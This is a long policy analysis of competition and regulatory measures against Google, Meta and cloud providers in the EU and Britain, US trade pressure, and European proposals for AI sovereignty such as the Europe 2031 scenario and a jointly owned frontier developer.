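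It is too early to measure the effect of the search remedies, but an experiment published in 2025 by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues gives some idea of what to expect. When they made American Google users choose a search engine, the market share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points. They paid other users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third wanted to keep it. Using Microsoft's data, they also estimated that access to Google's click data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5% to 24.8%. Bing already has a lot of data, however, so a small European search engine might gain more.

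### Google Search and Android under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for "gatekeepers", companies whose services connect businesses with consumers and have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The European Commission designated Alphabet, Google's parent company, a gatekeeper in September 2023, and the rules have applied to it since March 2024. The law covers search engines, operating systems, cloud services and virtual assistants, among others, but has no separate category for AI models.

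The Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results, and another €430 million for restrictions in its app store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Rijo (2026) calculates in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the search fine equals 0.13% of Alphabet's annual turnover, while the law allows fines of up to 10%.

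The order to change the search page could matter more than the fine. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reports that Google has started testing new designs but says they force it to remove features such as instant hotel prices, which it calls "product degradation". The decision doesn't cover AI Overviews, although Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them.

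Another rule requires Google to share search data with other search engines. Google began selling a dataset in March 2024, but only one company has bought a licence, and it took a small sample, according to PPC Land. On 16 July 2026 the Commission therefore specified in detail what Google must provide.

| | Google's own offer | The Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Rare searches | Left out unless at least 30 signed-in users typed the same text | Left out if they contain rare terms or are very long |
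| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days, otherwise as fresh as Google's own where feasible |
| Price | €1.6–9.9 million for each quarter's full dataset | Google's extra costs plus a limited return on capital |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they search the web |

Google's privacy filters removed 90–100% of unique queries but only 30–40% of all searches, because a few common queries make up most of the volume. A small search engine can learn from its own users what people want when they type "weather Stockholm", but it needs outside data for rare queries, such as one about herring quotas in a particular Swedish port, which its users may type once a year.

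Buyers can use the data to improve how they find and rank web pages but not to train general-purpose AI models, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. For example, Mistral could use it to make its assistant better at finding Swedish news, but the underlying model would stay the same. Sharing starts in January 2027, nearly three years after the obligation took effect.

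Google warns that the order endangers users' privacy. During the consultation it said its security team had needed less than two hours to identify people from queries shared under the draft rules. Google had an interest in finding such a flaw, but the danger is real. In 2006 the American company AOL published anonymised searches, and reporters soon identified one of the users. The final order puts each user in a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language, and requires buyers to pass independent audits. DuckDuckGo, an American search engine, objects that nobody outside Google will audit Google's figures on costs and filtering (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

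The order may also weaken European sovereignty. If OpenAI and DuckDuckGo buy the data, more American companies will hold information about what Europeans search for. They must protect it to European standards, but American authorities could still demand it under the CLOUD Act. Anonymisation limits what those authorities could learn about individuals, though they could still see what worries people in a particular region.

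The third measure concerns Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have. Only Google's Gemini can now use many of Android's most helpful features, such as waking up when the user speaks or carrying out tasks in other apps. Google must open 11 such features to competing assistants free of charge, most by August 2027, according to the European Commission. A Swede could then hold down the home button to ask Mistral's assistant a question, or have it order groceries in the background.

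Google can still require other companies to meet privacy and security standards before they use the five most sensitive features. A legal analysis published by Wolters Kluwer finds that the final decision lets Google keep some of the control that the April draft would have taken away. An assistant that can read a screen and send emails needs vetting, but this arrangement gives Google a role in vetting its own competitors.

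### Chatbots on WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses on WhatsApp, its messaging service, to exclude general-purpose chatbots starting in January 2026. Users would still have had Meta AI, its own assistant. Competition authorities feared that Meta would use its strength in messaging to win the market for assistants before rivals could establish themselves.

Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms in Italy. The Commission opened an investigation the same month for the rest of the European Economic Area. Meta then offered to let competitors back in for a fee. The fee in Italy was about 6 euro cents a message, so a user who received ten answers a day would have cost a chatbot company around €18 a month, which few free services could pay.

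On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports that this was the Commission's first interim order in a competition case since 2019. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029. Meta said it would appeal. According to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), Meta objects that the Commission is letting OpenAI and other huge companies use for free a service that many European businesses pay for.

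Meta has a point about who benefits, since the complainants included the Californian developer of an assistant called Poke, and ChatGPT had tens of millions of users on WhatsApp before the ban. But small companies have fewer other ways to reach people. Luzia, a Spanish start-up, found most of its early users through WhatsApp, while OpenAI can ask people to download its app. The order came about six months after the case opened, much faster than a usual antitrust decision, because the Commission only had to find a likely breach and a risk of serious and irreparable damage.

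### Publishers' content and the British rules

Google needs articles from newspapers and other websites to write its AI search answers. In December 2025 the Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers, who may be unable to refuse this use without losing their visitors from ordinary search. The investigation also covers YouTube. Google requires people who upload videos to let it use them, including for AI, while YouTube's terms bar competing AI developers from training on the same videos. The investigation has no deadline.

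Britain moved faster, using rules set in advance. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set conduct requirements for the company. On 3 June 2026 it required Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI search features and to more clearly attribute the content it uses (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*). Two weeks later the CMA added requirements on fair ranking and on letting users transfer their search data to other companies.

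The right to opt out may not get publishers much money. If ten newspapers report the national budget and Google needs only one report to write a good answer, nine can opt out and gain nothing, because Google will use the tenth. A local newspaper has a stronger position when it is the only one to cover a council meeting. But if it opts out and Google doesn't pay, the rule protects the newspaper's work, while the answer will rely on the council's press release and may be worse.

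The CMA's next proposal would give Android and Chrome users a choice of search services when they first use either product and once a year after that. In September 2026 the CMA (2026) extended the proposal to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, both American, and said it expected to decide by the end of the year.

Russia and the EU have both tried choice screens on Android, with very different results. After a settlement with Russia's competition authority in 2017, the local search engine Yandex's share of searches on Android phones rose from about a third to around half within two years. The EU got a similar screen in 2020, and Google's share barely moved. Yandex was already good and well known, while most Europeans had no strong local search engine to choose. A choice screen can help a domestic supplier only if people already want its product.

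### Cloud contracts and stakes in AI developers

Cloud services are at least as hard to leave as search engines. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British customer spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Moving data out costs money, and engineers have to rewrite software that depends on one company's tools.

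The EU has addressed competition in cloud services mainly through a general law, the Data Act. Since September 2025 it has given customers a right to switch cloud providers with no more than two months' notice, and from January 2027 providers can't charge them for switching. In November 2025 the Commission also began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, although they don't meet its numerical thresholds. The Commission aimed to decide within about a year.

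Cloud companies' investments in AI developers have mostly escaped merger law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for 15 months and concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had strong influence but hadn't gained control, so the partnership didn't qualify as a merger. The CMA also found that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic didn't qualify as mergers. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, in 2024, the CMA treated the deal as a merger but cleared it.

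The US Federal Trade Commission studied the same partnerships without trying to block them. Its January 2025 report found that the developers had agreed to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. This makes it harder for independent cloud companies, including European ones, to win the developers as customers.

Blocking the investments would have done little for foreign governments, because Anthropic would still be American without Amazon's money. The review that mattered most for Europe was probably the CMA's review of Microsoft's €15 million investment in Mistral in 2024. The CMA decided within weeks that the deal gave Microsoft too little influence to count as a merger. A full takeover by Microsoft would put Mistral under American control, as Google's purchase did with Britain's DeepMind. But regulators review mergers for harm to competition, and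 the deal might pass. France would then have to rely on its separate power to block foreign investments that threaten national security.

### Trade threats from Washington

The American government treats many foreign digital rules as attacks on American companies. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to digital services taxes and to examine the EU's digital laws. That August he threatened to restrict chip exports to countries with such taxes or rules. A government could therefore put its supply of AI chips at risk by regulating a search engine. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named European companies, including Mistral, that might face restrictions in response to the EU's treatment of American companies.

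Canada gave way fastest. Its 3% tax on the digital revenue of large companies was estimated to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, and the first payments, worth about $2 billion, were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and Canada dropped it two days later. The talks resumed but produced no agreement, and on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%. India had abolished its 6% tax on online advertising in April 2025, while Britain kept its 2% digital services tax in its May trade deal with the United States.

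These threats fit Clayton and colleagues' theory that a hegemon can pressure a government through several sectors at once. The tax mattered far less to Canada than access to the American market for its cars and steel.

The EU has been more stubborn. It announced the July 2026 fines while Washington was preparing new tariffs, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). The Irish Times' *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump’s threats* (2026) quotes the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, on a "duty to defend rule of law". But the fines were small, and the Commission stressed that its talks with Google had been constructive. It may have held back because of the tariff threats or because Google had begun to comply. Outsiders can't tell which, since the Commission would be unlikely to admit that the threats had influenced it.

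### What the remedies change for a foreign government

Few of the competition measures would reliably move users outside American jurisdiction, and several will help OpenAI more than anyone in Europe. If every Swede moved from Google to ChatGPT, Sweden's search market would change completely, but the same American authorities could still cut off the service or demand its data.

| Measure | Likely American beneficiaries | Likely European beneficiaries | What stays under American control |
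|---|---|---|---|
| EU search data | OpenAI, DuckDuckGo | Qwant, Ecosia, Mistral | The source of the data |
| Android features | OpenAI, Anthropic | Mistral | The operating system |
| Access to WhatsApp | OpenAI, Poke | Luzia | The messaging service |
| British choice screens | OpenAI, Perplexity | Ecosia | The phone software and browser |
| Right to switch cloud provider | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, from each other | OVH, Scaleway | The chips |

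The search data could do the most for Europe's independence. Qwant, a French search engine, and Ecosia, a German one, have long relied on results from Microsoft or Google, and they are now building a European index together. The shared data would help the two companies decide which pages to include and how to rank them, although the sharing would stop after five years. An AI assistant also needs an index to answer questions about current events, so a European model with a European index could still answer them if an American supplier cut Europe off.

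Measures that make switching easier also reduce the damage from a cut-off, even if nobody switches beforehand. A ministry that has already separated its documents and software from Microsoft's cloud, for example, can leave in weeks instead of years. In the model used earlier to estimate the cost of losing a supplier, raising the elasticity of substitution from 2 to 3 roughly halves the damage from losing 90% of supply. The Data Act and the Android order should raise the elasticity, but nobody has measured by how much.

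Competition law does least about the power to shape answers. A market with five assistants gives users more variety, but all five may share a slant. The EU's Digital Services Act, which is not a competition law, addresses this problem more directly. *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT, which has 159 million users in the EU, as a very large online search engine under the act. OpenAI must therefore assess the service's systemic risks, including those to elections and public debate, and submit to a yearly audit. The Commission can also demand internal data and explanations of how the system works, a legal power that outside researchers lack when they look for deliberate steering.

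### Whether the rules deter local companies

Critics say that European regulation hurts the companies it is meant to help. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search Data* (2026) argues that giving competitors data as fresh as Google's own would let them benefit from Google's investment without making their own, which would discourage innovation in search. ITIF is a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. By the same logic, a European start-up has less reason to build something original if it can buy a share of what Google has learned.

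American companies sometimes release new products late in Europe or leave features out, and blame EU rules. In 2024 Apple delayed several AI features for European iPhones, citing the Digital Markets Act. European developers who build on such features then start months behind their American competitors.

The best evidence that regulation can drive out small companies comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that after the law took effect in 2018, about a third of them disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps probably deserved to go because they misused personal data, but losses that large must have included useful ones.

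The GDPR applies to nearly everyone who handles personal data, while the DMA applies only to gatekeepers. None of the gatekeepers is European-owned; even Booking.com, based in Amsterdam, belongs to an American company. A Swedish start-up gets new rights from the DMA and hardly any duties. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) argues that shared data lowers the barriers that scale creates for competitors. The Commission has also tried to limit copying by barring buyers from using the data to reproduce Google's results systematically.

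Some of the consultation responses criticising the data-sharing plan were less independent than they looked. Google contacted more than 60 organisations and academics about the plan, and at least 30 of them later made submissions or contacted the Commission, according to PPC Land. At least 18 respondents had recent financial or professional ties to Google, and Google confirmed that it had paid several for taking part. The number of objections is therefore poor evidence of how widely people shared them, though these ties don't make the arguments wrong, and the Commission says it judged each one on its merits.

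The GDPR is a good reason to worry about rules that apply to every company, but a weak reason to oppose rules for gatekeepers. The conditions for access to Google's data can still shut out newcomers. A search company less than two years old qualifies only if it has raised more than €50 million, and every applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and must pass an audit before it receives any data. OpenAI can easily meet these conditions, but a new company with €2 million would have to run its search engine for two years without the data before it could apply.

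## Scenarios and proposals for building, bargaining or sharing control

Competition law can give customers more choice, but the frontier developers remain American. Some European writers propose going further by building a rival or bargaining for guaranteed access. Nobody can test such plans in advance, so supporters and critics rely on scenarios and expert argument. Scenarios can expose assumptions, but they are not measurements. A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than a vague one, even though each added event makes the whole scenario less likely.

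### Europe 2031

*Europe 2031* (2026), the scenario that caused the most debate in Brussels, is a story about a European Commission official who watches the EU decline. Daan Juijn, Stan van Baarsen, Judith Dada and colleagues published it in June 2026. Europe 2031's *About* (2026) describes the group as AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors who took no money from the AI industry and don't offer the story as a prediction. One member works for Google DeepMind and another is a partner in a venture capital fund.

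The story follows real events until mid-2026 and then becomes fiction. It assumes that AI will change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, within years instead of decades, and that weaker models will be a poor substitute for the best ones.

In one scenario, a developer publishes the weights of a model in 2027 that is as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and criminals use it to lock organisations out of their own systems. Organisations that had switched to European AI are hit hardest, because their defences are well behind the frontier. The United States and China then ban the publication of frontier weights, which removes Europe's main fallback. In 2028 the United States forces the Netherlands to stop ASML's remaining sales of chipmaking machines to China, and Europe gets nothing in return.

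In one scenario, compute is so scarce by 2029 that the United States rations frontier AI by country, and most of Europe loses half its allocation. European companies fall behind, and in 2030 the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and converts their plants into robot factories. Tax revenue shrinks as unemployment rises, and the euro comes under pressure. In 2031 Washington demands control of ASML. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or face both powers alone.

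To avoid this, the group recommends building tens of gigawatts of AI data centres in Europe, partly with American companies, in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. It also wants a small coalition of countries that are important to the AI supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The other recommendations are Danish-style labour laws that make dismissal easier but support workers who lose their jobs, investment in robotics and industrial AI, and a positive vision of what AI could do for society.

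Days after publication, the American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, three years earlier than in the story. Maximilian Negele, one of the group, says in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, that this "somewhat vindicated" the prediction but happened differently. The cutoff supports the premise that Washington can suddenly cut off its allies, but it is not evidence for the economic collapse that follows in the story, since access to the public model returned in under three weeks.

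### How much has to go wrong

Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, finds that the scenario depends on five premises: AI spreads through the economy within years, the frontier's lead lasts, the frontier is valuable to the companies that own it, it is also valuable to the countries that only use it, and Europe can compete in robotics and industrial AI.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They aren't independent, because very fast progress would make several of them more likely. Even a one-in-three chance of ruin would justify expensive precautions. Kaltheuner's better point is that the scenario describes the consequences of doing too little in great detail but leaves out the consequences of preparing for a future that never comes.

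The premise about the frontier's lead is the easiest to check. Kaltheuner cites Epoch AI's estimate that the gap between the frontier and the models behind it shrank from as much as one to two years in 2023–24 to three or four months in mid-2026. The scenario depends on that trend reversing, which could happen if the leading models speed up their own development. METR's finding that Anthropic's development has sped up is some evidence for this.

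Some of the politics in *Europe 2031* is implausible. In 2029, the EU considers trade retaliation against the United States but fails to get a qualified majority, which requires 15 of the 27 members with 65% of the population. In a May 2026 draft, the Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the three Baltic states vote against it and Italy abstains. Those seven countries have only about 28% of the EU's population, so the measure would pass unless another large member, such as Spain, also opposed it or abstained. The worry about disunity is still reasonable, because some members rely much more than others on American protection against Russia.

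### Energy and permits in exchange for access

The recommendation to work with American cloud companies has drawn the most criticism. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) accepts that Europe needs more compute but asks why American companies should build it and why Europe should run American models on it, given how far open-weight models have narrowed the gap. Caffarra, a competition economist, advocates a rival plan as a founder of EuroStack, a campaign for European technology at every layer.

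Caffarra argues mainly against a newer version of the bargain, in which America supplies the models and Europe supplies the factories and industrial data. To be useful to a manufacturer, a model would have to take in the company's trade secrets, prices and customer contracts. She argues that the profits would then go to whichever side had the better alternatives, and that no long-term contract could prevent this.

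A standard bargaining model shows how dependence on one AI supplier could weaken a buyer's position. Suppose a German toolmaker and an American AI supplier can earn 100 together. The toolmaker could earn 60 with another model, and the supplier could earn 20 elsewhere, so working together earns them an extra 20. If they split that equally, the toolmaker gets 70 and the supplier 30. Five years later, the toolmaker has built everything around the supplier's model and could earn only 20 without it. The extra is now 60, and an equal split gives each side 50. The toolmaker earns 20 less than before, even though the technology works just as well.

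The example also suggests a remedy that doesn't require refusing American models. If the toolmaker keeps a second model tested and ready, its alternative stays near 60 and it keeps most of its bargaining power. Caffarra is right about a company that lets its alternatives disappear, but she treats their disappearance as almost inevitable.

Von Thun, in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, makes a similar objection about data centres. American providers already control about 70% of Europe's cloud market, and the plan would give them more. The scale would also be enormous. According to Kaltheuner, the group wants 15% of the world's AI compute to be in Europe by 2031, which would mean going from about 2 gigawatts to 55. Running constantly, 55 gigawatts would use

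55 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 480 TWh a year

That is more electricity than Germany consumed in 2024. At the cost per megawatt implied by Mistral's loan, the additional data centres would cost about $1 trillion, and their owners would have to replace the chips every few years.

The group doesn't seem to have replied to Caffarra, but Negele answered much the same objection in his July debate with Kaltheuner. He said European companies weren't building enough compute and American investors would build it somewhere anyway. If they built it in Europe, he argued, a European government could threaten to shut it down when Washington restricted access. He denied that the plan meant spending public money or pensions on data centres, and was open to regulators doing more to shape the market.

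The threat would work only if Americans needed those machines. If data centres in Sweden mostly answered Swedish requests, shutting them down would hurt Swedes first. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* illustrates the deterrent with a continent that has 50% of the world's compute, far more than the 15% target. The Future Society's *European AI compute* leaves open whether a build-out would give Europe leverage.

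A better argument for hosting the chips is that, after a cut-off, a European government might be able to take over the data centres and run open-weight models on them. It would need the legal right to do so and engineers who could operate the machines, but it wouldn't have to frighten Washington.

RAND, an American research organisation, gave the EU similar advice, which it called "strategic indispensability". Negele led RAND's work on frontier AI in Europe until shortly before the scenario was published, so the two recommendations may not be independent.

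### Building a frontier model

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) sets out what it would take for other countries to own a frontier developer and estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, calls himself a sceptic and invites readers to treat the essay either as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless. He also had a large influence on the plot of *Europe 2031*.

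| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting compute at the start | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid connections | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The founding members would be the EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea free to join later. $125 billion a year is about 0.5% of the founders' combined output. Governments would own the company in its early years, as they did with the aircraft maker Airbus, and could sell shares later. A country that left early would lose what it had put in.

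Leicht warns that his numbers could be off by a lot. He budgets nearly $100,000 for each of 3 million chips, including the data centres, while Mistral's loan works out at about $60,000 per chip. The project would cost around $100 billion less at Mistral's price. He also sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year, but their pay comes to $3–5 billion. Neither correction changes the order of magnitude of the total cost.

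The harder problem is that the project would need Nvidia's chips, and Washington could refuse to license them. Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other inputs, which would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for the project. The threat might work, but Europe couldn't easily use it for anything else. The project would also need American AI agents to write its code until it had its own.

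If it succeeded, the members would have a frontier model that Washington couldn't switch off, though they would still need new American chips. The United States would also lose its legal route to the data. Influence over the model's answers would pass to the company and the governments that own it. Other countries could buy guaranteed access but would get no vote, so they would still depend on a foreign supplier.

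Leicht rejects the cheaper option of staying a few months behind the frontier. He argues that second-best models won't be enough if America withholds its best ones, and that countries might as well import if it doesn't. But this leaves out short interruptions like the one in June 2026. A model six months behind the frontier would have been good enough for most office work during those weeks. It would be much less adequate in the case Leicht has in mind, where the cut-off lasts years and rivals keep improving.

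### Controlling only some layers

In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (*Le Grand Continent*, 2026), Anu Bradford, a legal scholar known for her work on how EU rules spread abroad, looks for a path between the "illusion" of total technological sovereignty and resignation to being a vassal. Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to control inference and leave frontier training to others is a practical version of the same idea.

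The ransomware attacks in *Europe 2031* are a good warning against choosing the wrong layers. A rule that every public body must use European AI would apply equally to a fishing submission and a hospital's network defences. Tests of Kimi K3 on cyberattacks suggest that the hospital needs a frontier model much more.

In *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz recommends that Europe both reduce its dependence on the United States, by using smaller models where they are good enough, and build mutual dependence, by making itself useful enough to the United States that it can still get the best models. He expects even a brief lead to matter in cybersecurity, military intelligence and some financial trading.

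For the tasks a state runs on its own machines, selective control protects it well against refusal and against others reading its data, but only partly against slanted answers. Selective control also depends on other developers continuing to publish good models, which China and the United States both forbid in the scenario.

### Pooling among middle powers

Several proposals start from the fact that countries outside the United States and China have useful parts of the AI supply chain but not all of it. *Programmable Sovereignty*, published by the Portulans Institute, argues that regulation alone gives these countries too little power and that they should coordinate what each specialises in. Norway might host data centres, for example, while South Korea makes memory chips and France trains models.

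Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that the best opening is in AI for factories and robots, where Europe, Japan and South Korea have both the manufacturers and the operating data. It advises them to focus on products for which buyers care more about security and jurisdiction than cost, because China is already strong in this field. They will also face competition from Amazon, which, as Kaltheuner points out, runs more than a million industrial robots and rents computing to the start-ups that would compete with it.

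When countries pool their resources, anyone who threatens one member risks more if the others respond together. But the members would also compete for the same chips and investors, as Kaltheuner notes, and Washington could offer one of them a better deal to leave. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. He would require members to commit most of their money, staff and data centre access in advance and irrevocably.

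That commitment would protect the project from a member that changed its mind, but it would also reduce each member's sovereignty. If Sweden's government disagreed with how the project used its data or trained its model, it couldn't simply leave with its share. The EU already works this way in some areas, and Britain was excluded from the secure part of Galileo after it left.

### Making a guarantee credible

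A promise of access is worth little if the supplier can break it without consequence. Kaltheuner argues that the rationing in *Europe 2031* shows why the guarantees it proposes would fail, since Washington cuts Europe's allocation simply because compute is scarce. This isn't quite fair to the plan, because in the story Europe never builds the data centres that were supposed to back the guarantees. But the objection does apply to a written promise without such backing.

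A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI would be particularly weak against an order from the American government. The company would have to obey the order, and courts often excuse companies from contracts that the law prevents them from carrying out. For stronger protection, the American government itself would have to be a party, and a later administration could still withdraw.

A promise of continued service would be stronger if the customer had something to keep, such as an encrypted copy of the model stored in Europe, with an agreement that the developer would release the key if the service stopped for political reasons. The US government would have to license this in advance, and the developer would need to trust the people guarding the copy. Both would probably resist this for the newest model but might accept it for last year's, which would still be good enough for many ministries.

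Joint ownership gives states more control, because the owners help decide who gets access. But a European stake in an American developer would bring little more than dividends unless Europe had something America needed, as Intelsat's foreign members did.

### The argument against AI sovereignty

Some critics think pursuing AI sovereignty is itself harmful. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, the American legal scholar Frazier (2025) distinguishes weak sovereignty, where trusted allies control some layers of the AI stack, from strong sovereignty, where every layer is domestic. Frazier expects the pursuit of strong sovereignty to put governments and their armed forces in charge of AI. Money would move from medicine and education to weapons, researchers would share less, and each country's precautions would alarm the others.

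Frazier's warning fits the secretive, state-backed frontier project in *The Moonshot* much better than the programmes governments have launched so far, such as Switzerland's open model and India's health and translation services. Nearly all of these programmes are weak sovereignty in his terms, because they rely on foreign chips.

Frazier proposes access agreements in which sharing is the default and a country must justify any restriction. Countries could join at several levels, and those that accepted more transparency and inspection would get more advanced technology. This would help with refusal of access, and inspections might reveal slanted answers. But the United States would have to accept limits on its own discretion. Frazier was already criticising American chip controls when he wrote in April 2025, and the order of June 2026 moved further in the direction he feared.

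### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law.

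The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so both producer states would take part in the talks. But guaranteed access isn't among the compact's four subjects. Britain could get everything it has asked for and still lose access to a model overnight, perhaps for safety reasons that the compact would recognise. Independent checks could help detect slanted answers if they covered political bias as well as dangerous abilities. G20 agreements are usually not legally binding, so the compact would depend on governments choosing to keep it.

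### Which plans survive a wrong premise

| Plan | Refusing service | Reading data | Shaping answers | Premise it most depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared frontier developer | Strong protection for members if it succeeds | Strong against the United States | Members gain influence | The frontier is worth the cost |
| Hosting in exchange for access | Some protection if America needs the sites | Little change with American operators | Little change | The United States keeps its promise |
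| Selective control | Strong for tasks the state runs itself | Strong for those tasks | Partial, through retraining | Followers keep up and publish weights |
| Pooling by middle powers | Stronger bargaining position | Depends on who runs the service | More suppliers to choose from | States act together |
| Access agreements | Strong if enforceable | Depends on the terms | Possible through inspection | The United States accepts limits |
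| Manchester Compact | None directly | None directly | Possible through independent checks | Producer states comply voluntarily |

CFG's *AI preparedness* offers a way to choose policies without knowing which assumptions about the future are true. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, compared policy options across five possible futures, including an arms race between the United States and China and a period of international cooperation. It selected twenty options that it judged useful in all five, including a jointly governed "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. This method penalises plans that work in only one future, though the ratings are still expert judgements.

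By this test, a modest supply of chips and tested open-weight models does well unless developers stop publishing weights. Leicht's project does well mainly if frontier models are decisive and America is unreliable, and it also needs the coalition to last for years.

The experts who met at the Commission in April 2026 discussed both building frontier models in Europe and getting better access to foreign ones, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. Governments could start with the cheaper measures and wait to see whether the gap between the frontier and its followers grows. But Leicht expects American developers to become more secretive, so if a country decides only in 2029 to build its own model, the researchers it can hire may no longer know how the best models work.
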